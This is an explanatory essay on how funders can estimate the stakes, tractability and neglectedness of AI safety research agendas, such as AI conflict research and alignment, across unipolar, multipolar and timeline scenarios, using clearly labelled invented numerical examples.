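# Estimating the tractability and neglectedness of AI safety research in different scenarios

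## What is being estimated, and why scenario by scenario?

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Funders and researchers never have enough money or talent for all of it, so they compare problems, usually by roughly estimating how much is at stake, how quickly extra work would make progress (tractability) and how little work a problem already gets (neglectedness). All three can change depending on how AI develops, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

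Suppose a funder can pay for one new research team but does not know whether several comparable AI systems will share the world or one will dominate. The team could study how to stop powerful AI systems from threatening, extorting and fighting one another, or how to make a single powerful system reliably do what its developers intend, which the field calls alignment. If several comparable systems share the world, conflict between them may be one of the main dangers. If one system dominates, it has no serious rival to fight, and much depends on whether it is aligned.

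Whether a future with one dominant actor is worse than a future with many depends on which problem one has in mind. Looking only at conflict, Clifton's first guess in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is that one dominant actor is safer, because conflict is less likely once that actor has achieved dominance, though fighting could still happen on the way there. On alignment, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, tentatively prefer a world with many AI systems. In their thought experiment, each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all others, there is a ten percent chance that it shares those values. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may keep some influence inside a coalition, as small states do now. But people may also die as bystanders in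 a long war between the systems.

### The terms

A research agenda is a set of related projects aimed at one problem. The agenda in the funder's first option is AI conflict research, which is research on preventing destructive threats, bargaining failures and wars that involve powerful AI systems. Clifton's version, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, draws on game theory and international relations as much as on machine learning.

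One of its examples comes from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries want the same indivisible territory, and a war would harm both of them. Suppose they trust the same war simulator, and it gives one side a 70 percent chance of winning. They can then draw lots at 70 to 30 instead of fighting, so that each side keeps the chance it would have had and both avoid the harm of war. Much of the agenda concerns the obstacles to such deals. A side may be unable to commit to honouring the draw, or may have reason to misrepresent its strength. Clifton's agenda concentrates on research directions, while *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a later report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, concentrates on the dangers themselves. It covers miscoordination and collusion between AI systems as well as conflict.

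A scenario is one of a set of mutually exclusive ways AI development could go, specified well enough to say what would help in it. In a unipolar scenario, one AI system, or one group that controls AI, gains decisive power over all others. In a multipolar scenario, several systems or groups hold comparable power. The usual test for "decisive" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of an advantage large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter test, which requires an effective answer to every move an opponent could make. In that paper's multipolar scenario, outside forces such as a treaty hold AI systems back before any of them gains that advantage, but a single winner may still emerge later. The same future could then count as both multipolar and unipolar, so "multipolar" needs a date or period attached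 to keep the scenarios mutually exclusive.

Putting a probability on either is hard. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first powerful AI system wins outright whenever it can prepare an attack before a later rival can prepare a defence. With an average lag of 60 time units between the two systems, 6 to prepare the attack and 3 to prepare the defence, a unipolar outcome is almost certain. With a lag of 15 and an attack that takes 30 to prepare, its probability is about 0.3 percent. They argue provisionally for inputs that favour a single winner, but the gap between those two results fairly reflects how uncertain a funder is.

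AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. It is distinct from polarity, though people confuse the two. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, stresses that the risk is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, whether by one AI system or many. If a government dominated the world using obedient AI, the future would be unipolar without an AI takeover. A takeover could also happen in a multipolar world, if rival AI systems disempowered humanity.

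Scenarios can also differ by timelines, which are estimates of how long AI will take to reach a stated level. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, a current American front-runner very likely does this first, and safety funders have too little time to spend most of their money well. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the safety community has had twenty more years to grow. A funder can use these details to ask what a grant would do in each scenario, which isn't possible with only a label like "short timelines".

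### Three ratios

The standard way to compare problems breaks the value of extra work into three ratios. Stakes are the value gained per share of the problem solved (for the whole problem, simply the value of solving it). Tractability is the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in effort. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in effort that one extra unit of work brings: an eleventh researcher adds ten percent to a field of ten, and a thousand-and-first adds a tenth of a percent to a field of a thousand. Wiebe (2019), in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, writes the ratios out in this form, and the middle terms cancel when one multiplies them:

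$$\frac{\text{value}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more effort}} \times \frac{\text{\% more effort}}{\text{extra unit of work}} = \frac{\text{value}}{\text{extra unit of work}}$$

The funder wants to know the right-hand side. A unit of work can be a year of someone's labour or a dollar, as long as the unit stays the same throughout.

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, turns the ratios into a scoring system. Its scales are logarithmic, with two points for each factor of ten, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Consider a problem whose full solution would cut the risk of human extinction by 10 percent, which earns 16 points for scale (the charity's word for stakes). It earns 8 points for neglectedness if a hundred people work on it full time,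 and 4 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 1 percent of it, for a total of 28. In plain quantities, a hundred more people would solve 1 percent of the problem and so cut the risk by 0.1 percent, or 0.001 percent per person. The charity's conversion table gives the same figure for a score of 28.

The scores are less precise than they look. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of 3 points or less between two problems as a close call, and 3 points on these scales is a factor of about 30. It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", and that a motivated person could exploit this. The comparison between the funder's two options could be skewed in the same way. Conflict between AI systems is a fairly narrow problem, but "alignment" can mean one technique or an entire field, and its score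 will depend on which is meant.

### Where the framework came from

The framework came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. According to the wiki entry *ITN framework* (the initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness), Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2014), in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, used it to sort possible areas of American policy work and acknowledged that it was imprecise. The team thought they could tell an enormously important area from a reasonably important one, but not much more. They also couldn't assess importance entirely separately from tractability, because judging the value of a victory requires some idea of which victories are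 possible.

The mathematics came from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford. Cotton-Barratt (2014), *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, modelled research problems that would take an unknown amount of work to solve. The paper derived a formula for the expected benefit per dollar, which gave tractability a definite meaning. 80,000 Hours built its quantitative version on this work. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the charity first scored solvability qualitatively, then redefined it as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would solve. Doubling resources might remove 10 to 100 percent of the damage from an easy problem, and perhaps 1 percent from a slow one.

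The looser version is still in use. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* asks whether there are clear ways for a funder to contribute to significant progress, but doesn't express the answer as a ratio. That is reasonable for a first look at a field, but it makes it easy to count neglectedness more than once. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (Wiblin, 2016) describes how this happens. A neglected cause can also score well on importance, because neglect has left the problem serious, and on tractability, because nobody has yet tried the most promising approaches. AI conflict research could easily score higher on all three factors from the single fact that few people work on it. The ratios make this mistake harder, because each quantity appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator.

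### Two factors or three?

John Halstead, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, raised a more basic objection in 2019. He argued that anyone who can fill in all three ratios already knows what an extra dollar would achieve, and so doesn't need the three separate estimates. The framework is supposed to help people who lack that knowledge.

Halstead's reformulation defines tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra unit of resources. This makes neglectedness one of several influences on tractability instead of a separate multiplier. Other influences include political opposition, incentives and the amount of coordination a solution needs. To compare problems, one first ranks them by the ratio of their importance to the resources they already receive. One then judges whether the other influences would differ enough, if the problems were equally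 crowded, to overturn that ranking. The result is a rough ordering with no total score, which Halstead thought was the most the method could support. For decisions involving a lot of money, Halstead wanted direct estimates of cost-effectiveness wherever possible.

A decent reason to break the estimate into parts is that some people find it nearly impossible to say what another thousand dollars would do for AI safety, but can guess what doubling the number of researchers would do, and can count the researchers. They can then check each part against common sense.

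MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, attribute the disagreement to how returns change as more people work on a problem. They agree that "tractability" naturally means the progress that extra work makes, which already includes neglectedness. Separating the two is useful when returns diminish, because early workers take the easiest tasks and leave fewer for those who follow. The separation works best when each doubling of effort solves about the same further share of the problem. If every worker contributes equally, however many came before, the three-ratio definition makes a problem look more tractable the more people already work on it, since doubling the effort then means adding more people. This odd result is a good reason to merge the two factors when returns look constant.

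Estimating tractability and neglectedness separately helps answer the funder's question because they can change for different reasons from one future to another, which this debate mostly overlooks. Forethought expects governments and philanthropists to put more resources into preventing AI takeover if timelines are long, which lowers neglectedness. It also expects slower progress at the critical stage, which gives institutions more time to react and may make some of the work easier. Merging the factors would make it hard to see which effect was driving an estimate.

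### Why one overall score can mislead

Suppose that unipolar and multipolar scenarios are equally likely, and that two agendas are equally neglected in both. The first agenda has stakes of 100 in the multipolar scenario, where doubling effort would solve 10 percent of its problem, and stakes of 10 in the unipolar scenario, where doubling effort would solve 2 percent. The second has the same figures paired the other way, so doubling effort would solve 2 percent where its stakes are 100 and 10 percent where they are 10. Averaging each factor across the scenarios first gives both agendas stakes of 55 and tractability of 6 percent, so both score 3.3. Multiplying stakes by tractability within each scenario and then averaging gives 5.1 for the first and 1.5 for the second. MacAskill and colleagues note, about a related set of factors, that the expected value of a product is not usually the product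 of the expected values. These numbers are invented, and a gap of this size would still be a close call by 80,000 Hours' standard, but the gap widens as the factors vary more between scenarios. The solution is to multiply the factors within each scenario first, then weight the results by the scenarios' probabilities and add them up.

The product within one scenario is that scenario's leverage, meaning the expected value that an extra unit of work adds if the scenario occurs. (MacAskill and colleagues instead use "leverage" for how much easier progress is now than on average over the whole problem.) Leverage can depend heavily on who is doing or funding the work. In a note it labels rough, Forethought estimates that a future without AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if that happens by the end of 2027. Someone who could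 cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once could reduce risk by that much more in the 2027 case. Funders probably could not, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in so short a time. For work on improving the future once humanity has avoided a takeover, Forethought estimates that leverage is highest on timelines of ten years or more.

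## How is an agenda's value split across scenarios?

A funder has to choose an agenda before knowing which scenario will happen, so the expected value of extra work on an agenda is its leverage in each scenario, weighted by probability and added up:

$$V_a=\sum_s p_s\times\frac{S_{a,s}\times T_{a,s}}{R_{a,s}}$$

Here $V_a$ is the expected value of one extra unit of work on agenda $a$, and $p_s$ is the probability of scenario $s$. $S$ is the stakes, $T$ is tractability per doubling of effort, and $R$ is the total effort the problem receives in that scenario, so dividing by $R$ accounts for neglectedness. (If every doubling solves the same further share, the exact value is about 1.44 times higher, since the early part of a doubling achieves more than the late part. That constant is the same for every agenda, so it makes no difference to a comparison.)

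$R$ is harder to estimate than a headcount. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) counts all the work people will do on a problem before they need the solution, including work nobody has started yet. An agenda with fifty researchers today could receive a few hundred researcher-years of work if powerful AI comes soon, and many thousands if it comes late.

The entries for a scenario also have to describe the same problem. 80,000 Hours advises assessing scale and neglectedness as a pair, because defining the problem differently in each distorts the result. Tractability has to use the same definition too. If $R$ covers only specialists in AI conflict, $T$ has to be what doubling the number of those specialists would achieve.

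### An invented example

Suppose the funder choosing between AI conflict research and alignment faces a multipolar scenario with probability 0.4 and a unipolar one with probability 0.6. The stakes are 100 throughout, in arbitrary units. These figures and those below are made up.

| Agenda and scenario | Probability | Solved per doubling | Researcher-years | Contribution to value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
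| Conflict research, multipolar | 0.4 | 5% | 200 | 0.0100 |
| Conflict research, unipolar | 0.6 | 0% | any | 0 |
| Alignment, multipolar | 0.4 | 3% | 4,000 | 0.0003 |
| Alignment, unipolar | 0.6 | 4% | 2,000 | 0.0012 |

An extra researcher-year is worth 0.010 in conflict research and 0.0003 + 0.0012 = 0.0015 in alignment. Conflict research is worth almost seven times as much, even though it is useless in the more likely scenario.

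Nearly all of conflict research's lead comes from the last column of inputs, researcher-years. If both agendas had 2,000 researcher-years in every scenario, alignment would lead, with a value of 0.0018 against 0.001 for conflict research. The figure of 200 for conflict research is therefore worth checking before the assumptions about polarity. It counts only people who work specifically on AI conflict, and a wider count would shrink the lead.

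### When the probabilities matter

Arguments about polarity can still decide the matter if the probability is low enough. Let $p$ be the probability of a multipolar scenario. Conflict research is worth $0.025p$, and alignment is worth $0.00075p + 0.002(1-p)$. The two are equal when $p$ is about 0.076. This is the break-even probability, and above it the funder should prefer conflict research. In general, for two agendas and two scenarios,

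$$p^*=\frac{\text{alignment's lead in unipolar}}{\text{alignment's lead in unipolar}+\text{conflict research's lead in multipolar}}$$

where each lead is a difference in leverage. Here that is 0.002 divided by 0.002 + 0.02425.

With a break-even figure, a funder doesn't need a precise probability. On these inputs, the break-even probability of a multipolar scenario is 7.6 percent, so any estimate between 20 and 80 percent leads to the same decision. This doesn't settle the choice for everyone, because the highest and lowest results from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model fall on opposite sides of 7.6 percent.

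Sometimes there is no break-even probability at all. The difference in value between agendas $A$ and $B$ is

$$V_A-V_B=\sum_s p_s\,(L_{A,s}-L_{B,s})$$

with $L$ for leverage. If $A$ has more leverage than $B$ in every scenario, every bracket is positive, and no set of probabilities can put $B$ ahead. Better forecasts of polarity would then be worthless for this particular choice.

The example is closer to that situation than it looks. In the unipolar scenario, conflict research has a tenth of alignment's researcher-years, so it needs only a tenth of alignment's tractability to match it. If doubling the field's 200 researcher-years would solve more than 0.4 percent of its problem in that scenario, perhaps by preventing a war on the way to dominance, conflict research would be the better choice at every probability. Alignment would be the better choice at every probability if conflict research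 already had more than about 6,700 researcher-years in the multipolar scenario. The funder may learn more from checking whether the tractability of conflict research in the unipolar scenario is really 0% than from another forecast of who will lead in AI.

### Research that changes the probabilities

So far the probabilities have been fixed, and research has only improved matters within each scenario. Some work makes one scenario likelier than another. Research on how to verify a treaty between AI developers, for instance, might make it harder for one of them to pull ahead. The full formula needs a second term:

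$$V_a=\sum_s p_s L_{a,s}+\sum_s \Delta p_{a,s}\,W_s$$

$\Delta p_{a,s}$ is the change in a scenario's probability that one extra unit of work causes, and $W_s$ is the expected value of the whole future in that scenario. The probabilities must still add up to one, so the changes sum to zero. With two scenarios, the second term is the change in one scenario's probability times the difference between its $W$ and the other's.

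$W$ measures how good a scenario is likely to be, given everything people will do anyway. It is easily confused with stakes, which cover only the gain from solving one problem. For example, conflict research has high stakes in a world on the brink of an AI war, but that is no reason to try to bring such a world about.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unipolar future is worth 20 units more than a multipolar one. To match conflict research's 0.010, a researcher-year would have to raise the probability of the unipolar scenario by 0.05 percentage points. At that rate, 200 researcher-years would raise it by ten points, which seems like a lot for a small field. The difference in value could also be negative. Clifton's first guess was that one dominant actor is safer with respect to conflict, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards many AI systems. If they are right, making a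 unipolar future more likely does harm. Preventing wars within a multipolar scenario is useful whichever view is right.

Forethought's *Supplement* on the case for better futures uses a compact version of the same distinction. It approximates the value of the future as $S\times F$, where $S$ (surviving) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and $F$ (flourishing) is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Extra work can raise the probability of the good scenario or the value within it:

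$$\Delta(S F)\approx F\,\Delta S+S\,\Delta F$$

If, for illustration, $S$ were 0.8 and $F$ were 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the best feasible future, raising $S$ by one percentage point would add 0.001 and raising $F$ by one point would add 0.008. Forethought also considers neglectedness and tractability, and puts work on flourishing on a par with work on survival.

### Why averaging first can reverse the order

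Estimating one typical value for each factor, instead of computing the sum, sometimes works. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that someone who knows two of the three factors needs only the mean of the third, however uncertain it is. This shortcut becomes unreliable when two or more factors vary together.

The earlier example of averaging produced a false tie. It can also put the worse agenda ahead. Let two scenarios be equally likely, with stakes of 100 in one and 10 in the other, and let two agendas, X and Y, receive equal effort everywhere. Doubling the effort on X would solve 1 percent of the problem where stakes are 100 and 7 percent where they are 10. Doubling the effort on Y would solve 3 percent in both. Averaging first gives stakes of 55 for both agendas, with tractability of 4 percent for X and 3 percent for Y, so X leads by 2.2 to 1.65. Working scenario by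 scenario gives:

$$X:\;0.5(100\times0.01)+0.5(10\times0.07)=0.85$$

$$Y:\;0.5(100\times0.03)+0.5(10\times0.03)=1.65$$

Y is almost twice as good. X looked better only because most of its progress happens where there is little to gain. The size of the error is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

$$E[S\,T]=E[S]\,E[T]+\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)$$

For X the covariance is −1.35, exactly the gap between 2.2 and 0.85. For Y it is zero, because Y's tractability never changes.

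A negative covariance between stakes and tractability is quite plausible in AI safety. If alignment turns out to be very hard, the default outcome is probably worse and each extra researcher probably achieves less. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* makes a related point about average odds, using the example of a campaign to get a bill through a city council. The bill may have an even chance because the members are wavering, in which case a campaign could tip the vote. Or the odds may be even only because the campaigner doesn't know which way the members have already decided, in which case campaigning does nothing. Averaging "almost impossible" and "very easy" cases gives middling odds that make a problem look more tractable than it is. For work on flourishing, Forethought judges this a real but modest reason to lower the tractability estimate.

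Averaging can also underestimate an agenda's value, as it can with conflict research. Suppose that conflict between AI systems has stakes of 100 in the multipolar scenario and none in the unipolar one, and keep the tractability at 5 percent and zero. If the multipolar scenario has a probability of 0.4, the averages are 40 and 2 percent, and their product is 0.8. The correct figure is 0.4 × 100 × 0.05 = 2. Averaging first multiplies by the probability twice, once for the stakes and once for tractability. This underestimates any agenda that matters in only one scenario, and by a larger factor as that scenario becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.1, the average-first score would be a tenth of the correct one.

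The formula divides by effort, so using the average effort can understate the value of extra work when effort is uncertain. Suppose an agenda is equally likely to receive 100 or 1,900 researcher-years. The mean is 1,000, and dividing 1 by that gives 0.001. But the average of 1/100 and 1/1,900 is about 0.0053, more than five times as much, because an extra researcher is much more valuable if the field stays tiny. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends comparing the expected values of $1/R$ rather than the expected amounts of work.

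Cotton-Barratt also warns against averaging the ratio of one agenda's value to another's. Suppose A is worth 4 and B is worth 1 in one scenario, and the values swap in a second, equally likely scenario. A's value divided by B's is 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second, which averages to 2.125. Dividing B's value by A's gives the same average, so each agenda seems to be about twice as good as the other. Calculating each agenda's expected value before dividing avoids this contradiction, since both expected values are 2.5 and their ratio is 1.

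Averaging first sometimes causes only a small error. For alignment in the conflict example, it gives 0.0013 instead of 0.0015, and the ranking doesn't change. The error is small because alignment's stakes are constant and none of its other factors more than doubles between scenarios.

### Why neither probability nor leverage is enough

In that example, a funder who plans only for the most likely scenario, the unipolar one, picks alignment and gives up most of the available value. If the funder instead looks only for the greatest leverage, they pick conflict research, and would do so even if the probability of a multipolar scenario were 1 percent, in which case alignment would be about eight times better.

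People discussing timelines tend to make the first mistake. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people pay far more attention to how likely different timelines are than to how much anyone can achieve in them. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) shows how much this can matter with the example of someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028, then make them 40 percent more effective through 2036. tlevin uses AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough view of when the most important decisions about AI will happen: 15 percent before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. On those weights the degree is worth doing, because a simple tally through 2036 gives 1.4 × 45 = 63 for studying first and 60 for starting work immediately.

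tlevin then adjusts for how much one person's work can achieve in each period, multiplying the weight before 2029 by three and dividing the weight after 2036 by three. Rescaled to add up to 100, the weights become about 44, 24, 19 and 13 percent. The same tally now gives 60 for the degree and 87 for starting immediately. tlevin concedes that the multipliers may be totally wrong. They come from reusing answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024. Leaving them out, however, amounts to setting them all to one, which is also a guess.

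Cotton-Barratt had applied the same logic to AI safety research in 2015, comparing work for a world where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for one where it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The stakes cancel out because both kinds of work aim to avert an existential catastrophe. Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the other inputs. Their median guess was that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one. They also guessed that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work, and that present-day work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem because people could see its shape more clearly. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario came out about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

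That model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which extra work attracts more work, so that a field one percent larger today stays one percent larger permanently. The relevant quantity is then the work people have already done. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which puts the later problem ahead. The guesses varied so much that swapping one person's for another's could have reversed the conclusion. They are also out of date, since tlevin, following Greenblatt, gives even odds of AI fully automating AI research by March 2031, which would make the early scenario look more likely now.

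Leverage alone is also not enough to set priorities. Forethought's comparison of timelines deliberately leaves out their relative likelihood, so readers have to supply the probabilities before deciding what to work on. As a shortcut, Delaney suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date with a 30 percent chance that AI arrives before it. This is partly because it is easier to abandon plans for short timelines if AI turns out to be slow than to speed up plans for long ones. Delaney acknowledges that in theory one should weigh an action's effects across all timelines by their likelihood. A single date is easier to plan around, but it can't be used to compare an action that helps a little on every timeline with one that helps a lot on a few.

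#### When scenarios shade into one another

Two or three scenarios are a simplification, because many of the things that define them vary continuously. In that case the sum becomes an integral, with a probability density $f(x)$ in place of the separate probabilities:

$$V_a=\int f(x)\,L_a(x)\,dx$$

Let $x$ be how many months the leading AI developer is ahead of its nearest rival, from 0 to 20, and suppose that shorter leads are more likely, with probability density $f(x)=(20-x)/200$. The agenda is research on agreements between the two developers. Assume that extra research achieves nothing when the lead is zero, because both developers already have every reason to negotiate, and nothing at 20 months, because the leader has no reason to. Between 0 and 20 months, the leverage of extra research is proportional to $x(20-x)$, which peaks at 10 months.

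The most likely lead is close to zero, where the research is useless, while leverage is highest at a lead of 10 months. Probability multiplied by leverage peaks at about 6.7 months, so someone who planned by likelihood or leverage alone would miss the peak. Leads shorter than 10 months account for 69 percent of the research's expected value.

People often assume that the lead will fall in the range where their work matters, and plan only for that. In this example, leads of 5 to 15 months contain 69 percent of the value, but there is only a 50 percent chance that the lead falls in that range. A plan that relies on four independent assumptions, each with a 50 percent chance of being true, has about a 6 percent chance of fitting the real world. Multiplying the value in each scenario by its probability accounts for the chance that the assumptions are wrong, and helps a funder see when the money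 would do more good elsewhere.

#### Planning around unlikely scenarios

The weighted sum could imply that most AI safety researchers should prepare for one system suddenly leaping far ahead of everything else, even if few of them expect it. Many people would find that conclusion uncomfortable, but research might help more in that scenario. If AI progresses gradually, dangers such as political instability, or the world settling into a bad arrangement that it can't escape, become more important relative to alignment failures. Reducing those dangers may take stronger international institutions than have ever existed, and perhaps no amount of research could create them. Alignment, which matters relatively more if one system leaps ahead, may be more like a technical problem that enough good researchers could eventually solve.

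The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on estimates of tractability, which are usually much weaker than estimates of probability. People have argued for years about how likely a sudden leap is, but far fewer have tried to estimate what a thousand researcher-years would do about political instability. It makes sense to work on estimates of tractability before a whole field sets its agenda around an improbable scenario. Some effort should also go to scenarios that currently look hopeless, because they could become tractable. If most of the effort has been going to a scenario with a 5 percent probability, and one with a 10 percent probability becomes equally tractable, with similar stakes and crowding, the next researcher would do more good working on the more probable one.

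### Dividing a fixed budget

The comparisons so far are for one extra unit of work. They don't imply that the winning agenda should get all the work, because its advantage shrinks as more people join it. If returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort solves about the same additional share of a problem, the best overall split follows a simple rule.

Let $x_i$ be the total effort on agenda $i$, and let $w_i$ be its probability times stakes times tractability. The task is to maximise

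$$\sum_i w_i\log_2 x_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i x_i=B$$

where $B$ is the whole budget. One more unit on agenda $i$ adds value in proportion to $w_i/x_i$. If that ratio were higher for one agenda than for another, moving a unit to it would do more good, so at the best split the ratios must be equal. Effort is then proportional to $w_i$:

$$\frac{x_i}{B}=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The rule gives the best division of effort, so it doesn't include neglectedness, which measures how far the current division falls short of the best one. If two agendas each serve one scenario and have the same stakes and tractability, each agenda's share equals the probability of its scenario.

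Alignment helps in both scenarios of the conflict example, so its weight $w$ is a sum over the two. If the same researcher-year counts in full whichever scenario occurs, alignment's weight is 0.4 × 100 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 100 × 0.04 = 3.6. Conflict research has a weight of 0.4 × 100 × 0.05 = 2, so it should get 2/5.6, or about 36 percent, of the budget, and alignment should get about 64 percent.

Alignment gets the larger share because it helps in both scenarios, but the next researcher-year should go to conflict research, which came out ahead by a factor of almost seven because the field is so far below its share. With the original figures for alignment, conflict research would stay ahead until it had grown from 200 researcher-years to about 1,300. A funder who can pay for only one team should therefore fund conflict research, while someone directing the whole field's budget should aim for the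 split.

The rule adds the values of the two agendas, which may be wrong within a scenario. A multipolar future might go well only if the AI systems are aligned and also avoid war, in which case the chances of the two multiply. For problems that multiply, *When causes multiply* recommends dividing resources locally in proportion to each problem's elasticity, the percentage improvement that one percent more resources would bring. This resembles the logarithmic rule because the logarithm of a product is a sum, but the stakes are no longer independent. If the chance of alignment were only 50 percent, and peace between misaligned systems were worthless, solving the conflict problem would be worth 50 instead of 100. Progress on alignment would then make conflict research more valuable.

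Logarithmic returns also assume that the earliest work on a problem is the most productive, but a new field may need a minimum number of people before it makes progress. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, studied projects where each extra dollar at first achieves more than the last and only later achieves less. Below a certain total budget, the best plan is to put everything into one project. As the budget grows beyond that level, a project's share can jump or even fall. If conflict research needs, say, thirty people before it produces anything useful, a funder who can pay for only ten should either find partners or not fund it.

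## How can tractability within a scenario be estimated?

Nobody knows how much work it would take to prevent wars between powerful AI systems, even to within a factor of a thousand. Cotton-Barratt gives other examples of such problems, including economical fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture in number theory and a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but a planner can estimate the cost fairly well. When the work a problem requires is this uncertain, one can still roughly estimate its tractability from the uncertainty itself.

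### Why each doubling has a similar chance

Suppose that work on a problem achieves nothing until total effort reaches some threshold, at which point the whole solution arrives. The threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 10 million researcher-years, with no reason to favour one order of magnitude over another. There are about 20 doublings in that range, so each has about a 5 percent chance of reaching the threshold. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years is as likely to solve the problem as going from 5 million to 10 million. That is the basic argument for logarithmic returns. If the lowest plausible threshold is $x$ and the highest is $y$, the chance of success by the time effort reaches $z$ is

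$$P(z)=\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

and one more unit of effort adds $1/(z\ln(y/x))$. The $1/z$ is neglectedness, and the rest depends only on how wide the range is.

Cotton-Barratt suggests using this model when no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about 30 percent of the probability. Beliefs about difficulty usually peak somewhere and tail off on both sides, but in Cotton-Barratt's example this flat model is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

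A later essay by Cotton-Barratt turns the model into a measure of tractability for problems that people have already worked on. Expressed per doubling, it is

$$T\approx\frac{p}{\log_2(y/z)}$$

where $z$ is the effort so far and $p$ is the probability that a total effort of $y$ would be enough. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a thousand times the present effort would solve the problem of AI conflict. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so tractability is 5 percent, the figure in the invented example for conflict research in a multipolar scenario. Someone who thinks it would take a million times the present effort to have the same chance gets 2.5 percent. The two disagree about difficulty by a factor of a thousand, but about tractability by only a factor of two.

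Years of failure should change the estimate, though perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose a problem has a 50 percent chance of being impossible and a 50 percent chance of being solved within the next ten doublings, with each doubling starting at a 5 percent chance of success. After five doublings without success, the chance that the problem is soluble falls to 33 percent. But the solution could now lie in only five doublings, so the next one has a 6.7 percent chance. In practice, researchers learn more from failure than the fact that they failed, and what they learn can be much more discouraging.

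*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that a common argument for urgent work treats a best guess about a problem's difficulty as if it were certain. For example, someone estimates that a problem needs 1,200 researcher-years, expects it to get 1,000 before the deadline, and concludes that another 300 would make the difference. Under the model, if the threshold could be anywhere across six orders of magnitude, going from 1,000 to 1,300 researcher-years adds only 1.9 percentage points to the chance of success. The post recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that one's own effort probably won't decide the outcome, and that a small chance that it will may still justify the effort.

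A research agenda usually contains many problems. Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field should have roughly logarithmic returns if its problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the others. A simple simulation modelled a field with 200 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, with effort divided equally among those still unsolved. Extra work was worth 1.9 times as much after 1,000 units of effort as after 2,000, close to the factor of two that exactly logarithmic returns would give. With only 100 problems the factor was 1.4, because the field was running out of problems.

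*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also cites some real-world support for the approximation, including data on drug approvals, the history of research and experience curves, which track how costs fall as an industry produces more. But the approximation is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field. AI conflict research is near its beginning, and much of the value of alignment research might come from one or two discoveries, so the approximation isn't an ideal fit for either agenda.

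### The hundredfold range

80,000 Hours' scoring system lets solvability vary by a factor of about 10,000. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that the range is usually much narrower. In the paper's baseline case, one doubling of effort has a 10 percent chance of solving the problem. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1 percent chance per doubling, so reaching a 10 percent chance would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort.

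Kwa thinks that most solvable problems are easier than that. With a thousand times the resources, humanity would surely have had much more than a 10 percent chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling of resources, but important and neglected problems are rarely that tractable. This leaves a range of 1 to 100 percent per doubling.

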